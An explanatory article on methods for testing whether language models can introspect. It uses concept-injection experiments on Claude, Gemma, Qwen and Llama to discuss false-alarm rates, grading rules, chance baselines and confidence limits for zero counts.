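# Chance-corrected and raw success rates in claims that language models can introspect

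## The concept injection experiment and its headline figure

Concept injection tests whether a large language model can report on what is going on inside it. A researcher takes a numerical pattern that represents a known concept, such as "oceans" or "bread", adds it to the model's internal activity while the model answers, and asks whether the model notices anything. Because the researcher chose the pattern, they can check whether the reply is correct. Ordinary conversation doesn't allow this check, and a model trained on human writing can imitate how people describe their own minds whether or not it has any access to its own workings.

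The best-known result concerns Claude Opus 4.1, a model the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, with the pattern added in the right place and at the right strength, Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first put the paper online in October 2025, and a second version followed in January 2026. The press quickly picked up the number. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time "under optimal conditions". In *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, an article for IBM, Brodsky wrote that systems "occasionally noticed" the tampering, a phrase that omits whether they also named the concept.

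Whether a success rate of one in five is poor or impressive depends on how often the model claims to notice a thought when nobody has injected one. If it also does that one time in five, its claims carry no information about the injection. The figure's meaning also depends on what the graders accepted as a success, and on how many injection places and strengths Lindsey tried before picking the best.

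### Activations, layers and concept vectors

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and writes its answer one token at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer does a calculation on the list and adds the result back in. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer, and they encode whatever the model has computed about the text so far. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to a human reader.

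A list of numbers like this is a vector, and one can add or subtract two vectors of the same length entry by entry. For some years before Lindsey's experiment, researchers had known that they could push a model's output towards a topic or a tone by adding a suitable vector to its activations, which is called activation steering. In concept injection, researchers steer the model in this way and also ask it about the steering.

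To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the activations on the last token before the answer. These activations reflect the word, but also what all such requests have in common, such as the fact that a user has made a request and a reply comes next. To remove this common part, Lindsey recorded activations in the same way for a list of 100 baseline words, such as desks, gondolas and patience, and subtracted their average. The result is the concept vector for dust, which is roughly the difference between being about to discuss dust and being about to discuss just anything. Each layer has its own version of the vector, which is injected at the layer it came from.

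Lindsey's evidence that the vector represents dust is behavioural. When enough of the vector is added, the word starts to influence what the model writes. This is decent evidence that the vector carries the concept of dust, but weaker evidence that it carries only that concept. Lindsey lists as a limitation that a vector may have meanings for the model besides the intended one. If the vector for "silver" also carries the concept of jewellery, for example, a model could report jewellery, describe its own state quite accurately, and still be marked wrong.

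The last setting is the strength, the number that multiplies the vector before it is injected. At low strengths the model typically reports nothing. At high strengths it talks about the concept instead of answering the question. With the "vegetables" vector at high strength, for example, Opus 4.1 wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At even higher strengths the text is often garbled. Any ability the model has to notice the injection therefore shows up at strengths between the low and high ones.

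### What happens on a trial

Each trial opens with a short scripted conversation. In the user's first message, a researcher explains that they have access to the model's neural network, have found patterns in it that correspond to concepts, and can inject these patterns as "thoughts". The researcher adds that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. The model's reply is a scripted "Ok". The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

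In an injection trial, Lindsey added the vector from the line break just before that question until the end of the answer, so it affected every token the model wrote. A steered model tends to mention the concept sooner or later. Once the word "ocean" has appeared in its answer, the model could notice that the word is out of place and infer that someone has interfered, just as an outside reader could. Lindsey therefore required the model to claim to notice a thought before mentioning the concept. This was one of several grading rules behind the 20%.

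In one of Lindsey's examples, with the vector for "constellations" added, Opus 4.1 immediately said it detected an injected thought about constellations and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. In another, with the vector for "ocean" added, it said it detected nothing, then remarked that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The second answer is a failure, even though the vector clearly affected the output.

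The 20% figure comes from a more mechanical procedure than the paper's most striking transcripts, and does not include them. In one of those transcripts, the model detects an "all caps" vector and links it to loudness or shouting. Lindsey made that vector by a different method, subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for one written in capitals, and acknowledges cherry-picking the prompts and injection strengths for such examples.

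That procedure used 50 test words, such as dust, satellites, bread and silver, none of them on the baseline list. Lindsey tried four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at layers spaced roughly evenly through each model, and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, drawing the words at random. The answers ran to 100 tokens and were sampled with the usual randomness, so repeating a trial could give a different result. Lindsey tested nine production (publicly released) versions of Claude, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, as well as unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Across 100 control trials with nothing injected, the production models gave no false alarms.

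For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. A 20% success rate over 50 trials is ten successful answers, a calculation that is not in the paper.

The same counts show that the fifty-fifty split Lindsey described in the prompt didn't match the actual mix of trials. Four strengths at a single layer already multiplies out to 200 injection trials, against 100 controls. This doesn't affect the percentages, because each kind of trial has its own total. A model that believed the prompt and guessed accordingly would claim to detect a thought on about half of the control trials. Opus 4.1 never did, so its default answer under this prompt is a firm "no", and something has to change that default before it says "yes".

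### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists met the same problem long ago when they asked people whether they had heard a faint tone. Some listeners say "yes" at the slightest excuse and others hold back until they are certain, so counting the tones that a listener reports mixes up good hearing with a readiness to say "yes". The remedy is to include trials with no tone and keep track of all four things that can happen. For concept injection they are these:

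| | Model says "yes, I notice a thought" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Injection trial** | Hit | Miss |
| **Control trial** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The detection rate is the share of injection trials that are hits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control trials that are false alarms. The remaining injection trials are misses and the remaining control trials are correct rejections, so these two rates are enough to describe the whole table.

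Lindsey's 20% is the rate at which the model both detects an injected concept and names it correctly. If the vector stands for denim and the model says it notices a thought about elephants, the trial counts as a hit in the table but not towards the 20%. The detection rate for the same model, layer, strength and prompt cannot be lower than 20% and may be higher.

Two hypothetical models each complete 100 injection trials and 100 control trials. Both name the right concept every time they say "yes" on an injection trial.

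| Invented example | "Yes" and the right concept, out of 100 injection trials | "Yes", out of 100 control trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 |

Both models would have a headline success rate of 20%. Model A answers "yes" only when there has been an injection, so its "yes" is reliable evidence of one, although it misses most injections. Model B answers "yes" equally often with and without an injection, so its "yes" is no evidence that one occurred.

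Model B may be able to name an injected thought even though it cannot tell when one has been injected, because the vector pushes it to talk about denim. If it says "yes" for reasons unrelated to the vector, it still has to say what the thought is about, and denim is the word it is most likely to produce. The part that needs explaining is therefore why a model says "yes", not how it names the concept. Lindsey makes much the same point about the real experiment: once a model has said that it notices something, it is not surprising that it goes on to talk about the concept, as steered models generally do.

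The support for the headline figure therefore comes largely from the control trials. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 of them, so it looks like Model A, although 100 trials cannot show that its true false-alarm rate is exactly zero. Some of the helpful-only variants in Lindsey's comparison resembled Model B, in that they often claimed to detect thoughts when there was nothing to detect. Quoting their success rates without their false-alarm rates would be badly misleading.

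### What Lindsey concluded

Lindsey claims that current models have some "functional introspective awareness" of their internal states. The definition has four parts. A model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must run inside the network, not through words the model has already written. Finally, the model must somehow register that it is in the state, rather than just producing a word that the state makes likely.

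The experiment tests the first three requirements fairly directly. Naming the right concept shows accuracy, the injection supplies the causal link, and requiring the model to report an injected thought before naming it is meant to exclude a model that reads its own output. The evidence for the last requirement is indirect. Lindsey argues that an urge to say "denim" is not enough for a model to answer whether it has an injected thought, so a model that says "yes" with the vector in place and "no" without it must have represented something about its own condition, if only that something was unusual. Lindsey acknowledges that the paper does not demonstrate such a representation directly.

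Lindsey heavily qualifies the claim that models can introspect, writing that "failures of introspection remain the norm", that the ability is highly unreliable and depends on context, and that the mechanism behind it could be shallow and narrow. Models never encounter injected vectors in training or ordinary use, so it is unclear how the result carries over to more natural conditions. Most of what a model adds about its experience, such as a thought feeling intrusive or overly intense, may be embellishment. Lindsey takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

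The paper's claim is close to an existence proof that at least one model sometimes introspects. For that purpose, a 20% success rate with no false alarms is much better evidence than 60% with 50% false alarms would be. The 20% figure does not establish how good models are at introspection, or whether one model is better at it than another.

Other researchers soon adopted the protocol. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used the same two-step conversation with 821 concepts and also found no false alarms on its control trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) kept most of Lindsey's wording but had the model begin its answer with a 1 for no injection or a 2 for an injection. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) described Lindsey's result as looking "a lot like introspection". But Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*,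 reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and judged the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, and that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

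## What counts as a successful trial

Lindsey counted an answer towards the 20% only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to notice a thought before or while naming it. Other researchers have run nearly the same experiment with fewer or different requirements, and they also call the result a success rate or an introspection rate. One paper's 20% and another's 54% may therefore measure different things, and the model with the higher figure isn't necessarily better at introspection.

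### Detecting, naming, and naming on demand

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give the most explicit definitions. Lindsey is one of the authors, and most of the experiments use Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose weights are public. They score injection trials in three ways:

| Rate | Definition | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | P(detect, given injection) | Say that it notices an injected thought |
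| Detect-and-name rate | P(detect and identify, given injection) | Say that it notices a thought and name the right concept |
| Forced naming rate | P(identify, given injection and a prepared opening) | Name the right concept after the researchers have written the start of its answer |

The model continues from the prepared opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". It no longer chooses between "yes" and "no", so the forced naming rate measures only whether it can produce the right word.

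The detect-and-name rate is often much lower than the detection rate. At strength 2, Gemma3-27B detected the injection on 10.8% of trials, and both detected it and named the concept on 4.6%. The forced naming rate can be higher than both. In a test with 100 concepts at strength 4, the model detected the injection on 39.5% of trials when it answered freely, but named the right concept on 57.7% when the researchers supplied the "yes". The 18-point difference, which the paper does not calculate, suggests that on at least 18% of trials the model could have named a concept it would not have claimed to notice.

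Lindsey also requires the model to report noticing a thought "prior to, or along with" naming it, a rule that Macar and colleagues copied almost word for word into their own grading instructions. "I think I detect an injected thought about denim" passes because it reports the thought and names it together. "I find myself being drawn to the idea of denim" also passes, although it never mentions an injection. In a trial with the "amphitheaters" vector, Opus 4.1 failed because it denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then said that it had found an injected thought.

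Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, would have scored that answer differently. They graded the order of detection and naming separately. Their instructions to the grader include an invented answer in which a model outputs "algorithms" and then infers that this must be the injected thought, and they count it as a detection with a correct name. The disagreement may affect few of their trials. When they timed the answers of one of their two models, the "yes" or "no" tended to come before the name of any concept, and in many answers it was clear from the first token.

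A fixed answer format can serve the same purpose as the rule about order. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. On each trial the model filled in three fields: the main object in the image, whether it noticed an injected thought, and what the thought was. A trial counted as a success if the model answered "yes", gave the right concept as the thought, and did not also give it as the object in the image. Because the image field comes first, the last requirement excludes answers in which the model had already written the concept before saying whether it noticed a thought. With a plain gray image, Gemma3-27B detected the injection on 44.7% of trials and met all three requirements on 34.7%.

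### Answers that make no sense

Strong injections often produce garbled text, which researchers score differently. Lindsey counted an incoherent answer as a failure, so it stayed in the total of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues did the same for detection, telling their grader to mark a repetitive or garbled answer as a "no". Lederman and Mahowald removed garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers from the total, arguing that such answers provide no evidence about introspection. They kept answers in which the model denied having any thoughts to inspect.

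Excluding incoherent answers can raise the detection rate a great deal. Suppose a researcher runs 100 injection trials, 50 answers are incoherent, and the model says "yes" in 25 of the other 50. The detection rate is 50% among coherent answers and 25% among all trials. In general, the rate over all trials is the rate among coherent answers multiplied by the share of answers that are coherent.

Both rates are reasonable measures. The rate over all trials is how often an injection leads to a usable report, and the rate among coherent answers is how often the model says "yes" when it can still answer. But the coherent answers come disproportionately from the concepts and random draws on which the injection disturbed the model least, so a 50% rate among them doesn't mean that the model would also have said "yes" on half of the garbled trials if it had answered coherently.

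The problem grows as coherence falls. Lederman and Mahowald kept strengths for Llama, one of their two models, at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent at the worst layer. To take another invented example, at 5% coherence a 30% detection rate among coherent answers would be 1.5% of all trials.

Counting incoherent answers as failures can also mislead, particularly on a comparison trial where "no" is the right answer. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added random vectors to a longer stretch of the prompt, at most 2% of Gemma3-27B's answers kept the required format. The detection rate was zero, mostly because the answers were broken. If a paper gives the numbers of coherent "yes" answers, coherent "no" answers and incoherent answers, readers can calculate the rate either way.

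Some naming figures count only the trials on which the model said "yes", an even smaller total. Among those trials, Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B named the right concept 46.9% of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66.1% of the time for concepts it nearly always detected. These figures aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because his total also includes the trials on which the model noticed nothing.

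### "Yes", followed by "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald found a wide gap between detecting and naming. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta. For Qwen alone, 15 layers and five strengths made 61,575 injection trials. The figures below are averages over strengths, and they vary with the layer:

| Model | Detection rate, lowest to highest layer result | Correct naming, lowest to highest layer result |
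|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Qwen's detection rate peaked with injection at layer 30 and its naming rate peaked at layer 70, so the best layer for injection depends on which rate a researcher counts as success. For Llama, both rates peaked at layer 30, where about 41% of the "yes" answers had the right name (12.9 divided by 31.7, a calculation not in the paper).

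When Qwen said "yes" and then named a specific wrong concept, the concept was usually "apple" (3,542 of 4,733 such answers, or 74.8%). "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The word makes up about 0.003% of a standard sample of American English, and it is not among the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald injected. Macar and colleagues found that numbering the trial 30, instead of 1 to 10, reliably led Gemma3-27B to report apples too.

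Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then give a default word. They argue that if a model had partial access to the content of the injected concept, its wrong answers should be close to the right one, such as "cotton" for denim. Even with "apple" answers excluded, Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, which fits the default-word explanation.

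The grading weakens this argument somewhat. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader to be "VERY lenient" and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "cotton" for denim would probably have counted as correct. Few near misses could therefore appear among the wrong answers. But even with near misses included, Qwen's rate of correct naming never exceeded 13.9% at any layer, so there cannot have been many of them. On most of the trials where Qwen answered "yes" at its best layer for detection, it showed no sign of having identified what the thought was about.

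### Naming the right word by luck

A model that says "yes" and then guesses the concept will sometimes be right. A strong preference for certain words doesn't make this more common if researchers inject every concept equally often and accept only exact matches.

Suppose there are N concepts. For each concept, let *d* be the share of its injection trials on which the model says "yes", and let *g* be the share of the model's guesses that are that concept, whichever concept the researcher injected. A lucky success on a given concept requires the researcher to inject it (a chance of 1/N), the model to say "yes" (*d*), and the guess to fall on it (*g*). Adding up over all the concepts gives

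lucky success rate = (1/N) × (*d*₁*g*₁ + *d*₂*g*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*g*ₙ), where the sum runs over all N concepts.

Each *d* is at most 1 and the *g*s add up to at most 1, so the sum in brackets is at most 1 and the lucky success rate is at most 1/N. A model that always says "yes, bread" reaches this limit, because it is right only when the injected concept is bread. A model that always says "yes, apple" is never right if apple is not one of the injected concepts.

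Guessing would name the right concept at most 2% of the time with Lindsey's 50 words, 0.2% with the 500 concepts that Macar and colleagues used, and 0.12% with Lederman and Mahowald's 821. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so under exact matching, guessing would produce at most one success on average, whereas Opus 4.1 had about ten.

The ceiling applies only to a share of all injection trials, averaged over all the concepts. Among "yes" answers alone, guessing can succeed much more often. If a model said "yes" only when the concept was bread or silver, and always guessed bread, half of its "yes" answers would have the right name. The ceiling doesn't apply at all to a single concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected "programming" into Qwen-32B, and the model identified it 99.7% of the time. But it also answered "programming" 43.0% of the time,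 on average, when they injected something else, so it chose the word only about 2.3 times as often when it was the injected concept. The model identified "love" only 38.9% of the time, but chose it 8.1 times as often when it was the injected concept as when it was not.

Accepting related words raises the highest score a model can get by luck, because one guess can then be right for several concepts. If a grader accepts some guess for *k* of the N concepts, a model that always makes that guess is right on *k*/N of trials. Lederman and Mahowald's list includes fruit, banana, cherry, lemon and juice. If a grader accepted "apple" for those five, a model that always says "yes, apple" would score 5 in 821, or 0.6%, instead of the zero it would get under exact matching. For luck alone to produce Lindsey's 20%, the grader would have to accept the same guess for ten of the 50 words, and the model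 would have to say "yes" to all ten every time. A vague answer like "nature" could conceivably cover oceans, snow, volcanoes, trees and a few other words, but the successful answers that Lindsey prints are mostly much more specific, such as constellations or dust.

A grader can accept related words without raising the highest success rate that guessing can achieve, provided that each answer counts for only one concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a small program that measures similarity of meaning to match each answer to the closest of their 150 concepts. The answer was right only if that concept was the injected one. "Loyalty" could count as "dog", but then it could not count as any other concept, so the maximum for guessing stayed at 1 in 150, or 0.7%. In a different experiment, Lindsey had the grader choose which of ten words an answer was most related to. One was the injected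 concept and the rest were random, so chance was 10%.

If a study has already used a looser grader, shuffling can estimate how much luck contributed. The researcher pairs each answer with the concept from another trial and grades everything again. Any remaining matches can't result from injecting that particular concept, so their rate reflects both the words the model tends to use and how lenient the grader is. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared Gemma3-27B's 150 answers with unrelated concepts, none matched. This estimate is rough, because one would expect at most one match in 150 answers, but repeating the shuffle many times would sharpen it with little extra work. Even so, by this estimate luck accounts for almost none of the model's 34.7%.

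### Injection makes the word more likely

Ruling out luck doesn't establish that the model identified its own state. Steering alone makes the injected word more likely, but not the words from other trials, so answers shaped entirely by steering would match the right concepts far more often than the wrong ones, just as introspective answers would. Shuffling the concepts across trials therefore can't distinguish steering from introspection.

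Lederman and Mahowald tested how much naming depends on steering by stopping the injection at the end of the question, so that the model wrote its answer without it. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but with injection at layer 50 or later, it mentioned the right concept much less often than when the injection continued. The timing of the words also suggests that continued steering gradually overcomes the model's default guess. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while the right word took about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35.

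Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured the effect of steering directly. They applied the same injection with a prompt that did not mention thoughts and asked for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. They then compared how often each model gave the exact concept word under the two prompts:

| Model | Detects an injection | Detects it and gives the exact word | Gives the exact word when asked for any word |
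|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Gemma3-27B named the concept far more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word, so the general effect of steering on its choice of words does not account for its score. A model's detection rate can be a poor guide to how well it names the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest detection rate of the six models tested, but it produced the right word less often when asked about a thought than when asked for any word.

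This comparison depends on how strictly answers are graded. Gemma3-27B's score when asked about thoughts changes little, from 31.3% with exact matching to 33.3% with a language model as grader and 34.7% with the similarity program. Its score when asked for any word rises from 3.3% to 5.3% and then to 15.3%, because the similarity program accepts loose associations such as "loyalty" for dog. In a check against human judgments, the human accepted only 64% of the answers that this program accepted, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the stricter methods for the comparison.

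A baseline measured with an alternative question is also sensitive to wording. Lederman and Mahowald found that, without any injection, Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word, but 2.1% when asked to name the first word that comes to mind. If such similar requests can produce such different results, a single alternative question is an unreliable measure of what steering does by itself. An injected vector might affect the answer more when the prompt asks for a hidden thought than when it asks for any word, even in a model with no knowledge of its own state.

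The forced naming rate avoids much of this difficulty, because the model answers the same question and the researchers change only who writes the "yes". Gemma3-27B named the right concept on 57.7% of trials when Macar and colleagues supplied the "yes", and on 46.9% to 66.1% of the trials on which it said "yes" itself. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different sets of concepts. But if a model names the concept about equally well whether or not it claimed to notice anything, a correct name adds little evidence that it did notice.

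A test can avoid the problem if steering does not favour the right answer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten labelled places in the text and asked the model which place it was, or "none". There is no obvious reason why a vector for bread would make a model more likely to answer 6. They scored the most probable permitted answer at the first word of the reply, so they did not have to classify garbled text or decide whether to accept related words, and the model had no earlier output to read. "None" counted as wrong on an injection trial, and random guessing among the ten places would score 10%. Average accuracy ranged from 44% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 66% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. These figures are well above Lindsey's 20%, but they measure how often a model located the injection, which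 it can do without identifying the concept.

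## False alarms when nothing is injected

Google publishes Gemma3-27B in two versions. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned version has had further training to answer as an assistant. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues ran the concept injection experiment on both, injecting at the same layer:

| Gemma3-27B | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, at strength 4 |
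|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.5% to 41.7% at strengths up to 4 | 42.3% | −2.7 points |
| Instruction-tuned | 38.2% at strength 4 | 0% | +38.2 points |

The base version has a slightly higher detection rate than the instruction-tuned version. But its rate of "yes" answers is about as high on control trials, where the instruction-tuned version gave no false alarms.

The base version's false-alarm rate is not far below 50%, the share of injection trials stated in the prompt. A base model continues a text in any plausible way, and "yes" is perhaps about as plausible as "no" after that prompt. The instruction-tuned version strongly defaults to "no". Macar and colleagues traced this to features (recognisable components of the model's computation) in its later layers that promote "no". These features are most active when nothing is injected, and injecting a concept suppresses them. The main feature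 of this kind shows the pattern much more weakly in the base version.

### How training changes the default answer

Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage at which false alarms stop in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage. The base copy and the next one, which has learned to imitate example answers, both have many false alarms. In the second copy, the detection rate is 11.5 points below the false-alarm rate. False alarms fall to about zero only after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The detection rate is then 9.8 points above the false-alarm rate.

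A detection rate below the false-alarm rate seems to mean that injecting a thought makes the model less likely to report one. This may be partly because garbled answers count as "no" and are more common on injection trials.

Control trials are still needed when a model must correctly name the injected concept. After Macar and colleagues gave the imitation-stage copy of OLMo more imitation training, it detected and named 4.6% of injected concepts, compared with 3.5% for the official preference-trained copy. But the copy with extra imitation training had a detection rate 13.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate.

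Lindsey found the same pattern in Claude. The base models had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none had a net score above zero. This score, the detect-and-name rate minus the false-alarm rate, is harsh because any "yes" on a control trial lowers it, while a "yes" on an injection trial raises it only if the model also names the injected concept. A base model could therefore have a negative score even if it detected injections slightly better than chance.

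Some of the helpful-only variants also gave many false alarms. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often claimed to notice an apple or an elephant, and it also reported an umbrella, a carousel and the colour blue. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 succeeded on injection trials much more often than they gave false alarms, even by Lindsey's harsh comparison.

A model can have some false alarms and still tell injection trials from control trials. For example, Macar and colleagues removed the instruction-tuned Gemma's activation pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. At strength 2, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 points (the second figure is calculated here, not reported in the paper). Requiring zero false alarms would therefore rule out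 the version that better separates the two kinds of trial.

### "Are you experiencing anything unusual?"

All these results come from prompts that explain the experiment. Lindsey also tried a prompt that only asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The answer was "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with an injection at strength 2 in the layer that had worked best before.

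The 22-point rise is about as large as the headline 20%, but it is much weaker evidence of introspection. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had recognised the concept. With the "amphitheaters" vector it described architectural spaces layered within its processing, and with "memories" it reported that something was happening with memory. If 20% of answers would have been "yes" anyway, nearly half of the "yes" answers under injection would have occurred without it. The sample is also small. Assuming 50 trials of each kind, a 95% interval for the rise is roughly 4 to 40 points. The paper does not report this interval.

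The question is also vague. On an ordinary control trial, "yes, I detect an injected thought" is false, but "yes, something is unusual" is harder to call false, because the model may be commenting on the strange question. Subtracting the 20% removes the "yes" answers that would have occurred without an injection, but the remaining 22 points could come from any disturbance that makes the model's answers stranger. To test for this, a researcher would also need control trials with a meaningless vector injected.

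### What zero false alarms establishes

A model that always says "no" has no false alarms on control trials. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, almost never reported an injection under any condition. Having no false alarms is therefore informative only if the model also correctly reports a reasonable number of injections, and even then, how informative it is depends on the number of control trials.

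If a model's true false-alarm rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the probability that it produces no false alarms in *n* control trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A model with a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no false alarms in a test the size of Lindsey's, with 100 control trials.

The upper limit on *f* is the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record. A common choice is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

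(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large *n* the answer is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries. Depending on the number of patients, these reports were compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

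The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% at the upper end. The 95% intervals in most papers are two-sided and leave 2.5% at each end, so the exact upper limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or roughly 3.7/*n*. Several of the models with no recorded false alarms were tested on few control trials. One is a 7-billion-parameter model that Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained specifically to report injections (*Training Introspective Behavior*).

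| Control trials with no false alarms | Rule of three | Exact two-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1) | 3% | 3.6% |
| 60 (Fonseca Rivera, DeepSeek-7B after training) | 5% | 6.0% |
| 50 (Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B) | 6% | 7.1% |
| 30 (Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B) | 10% | 11.6% |

Fonseca Rivera gives the 6% limit. The other limits are calculations from the papers' counts.

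One hundred control trials are enough for Lindsey's main claim. Ten successes in 50 trials give a 95% interval of about 10% to 34% (again, a calculation not in the paper), and the lower end is well above the 3.6% upper limit for false alarms. Before training, Fonseca Rivera's model claimed to detect a thought on 4 of 60 control trials and 3 of 240 injection trials, so there was no sign that it could tell them apart.

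The 30 control trials for Qwen3-235B are harder to defend, given that Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on the same model. With injection at layer 30, its detection rate of 53.9% is far above any plausible false-alarm rate. At layer 80 the detection rate is 3.6%, and a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still produce no false alarms in 30 trials about one time in three. Lederman and Mahowald report that detection was above zero at every layer, but it needs to be above the false-alarm rate, and 30 control trials are too few to show that for the weakest layers. More control trials would have taken little compute, because they have no injection layer or strength to vary and one set serves for every comparison.

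A larger set of control trials may well turn up a few false alarms. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran 972 trials without an injection on Gemma3-27B and found three false alarms, a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 100 control trials would have a 73% chance of producing none. To bring the two-sided upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 1%, a researcher needs about 370 control trials without a false alarm. An observed rate of zero also makes d′ impossible to calculate without an adjustment.

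### When injections are rare

The difference between false alarm rates of zero and 3.6% matters little when half of the trials are injections, but a great deal when injections are rare, as they would be if someone relied on a model to report tampering during ordinary use. Macar and colleagues mention auditing and debugging as possible uses of such reports.

If 1% of 10,000 trials had an injection, a model with a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would produce 20 hits on the 100 injection trials and about 356 false alarms on the other 9,900. Of its 376 "yes" answers, 20 would be correct, or about 5%. If half of the trials had an injection, the same two rates would make 85% of the "yes" answers correct.

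The 5% is a worst case, because 3.6% is the highest false-alarm rate reasonably consistent with the evidence, and the true rate is probably lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against treating such a limit as a best estimate, which can make a true alarm look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter had tested positive for a genetic disorder in a screening programme that had previously recorded about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects roughly 1 baby in 250,000. Taking the false-positive rate as zero would make it certain that she had the disorder, while using the rule-of-three limit gives a probability of 1.8%. Winkler et al. combined the programme's record with expert opinion about the test and estimated the probability at 5.3%.

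For Opus 4.1, the answer depends heavily on what one assumes before seeing the 100 clean trials. The figures below keep the 20% hit rate and the 1% share of injections, and are worked examples rather than results from any paper:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms in 9,900 trials | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, the observed rate | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5%, the average estimate if rates near 0% and 100% seemed likeliest beforehand | 49 | 29% |
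| 1.0%, the average estimate if every rate seemed equally likely beforehand | 97 | 17% |
| 3.6%, the upper limit | 356 | 5% |

Winkler and colleagues point out that the starting assumptions in the two middle rows, which statisticians often use because they seem neutral, are not neutral when the count is zero. They note that the two assumptions give quite different answers in that case, and that both put half of the initial probability on rates above 50%. We can't tell from the 100 control trials alone whether an alarm from Opus 4.1 would usually be true or false in such a setting.

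Detecting more injections doesn't help much if false alarms rise too. Gemma with its refusal pattern removed detects 63.8% of injections, but it also raises a false alarm in 7.3% of trials with no injection. If 1% of trials were injections, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

### The rate depends on the wording

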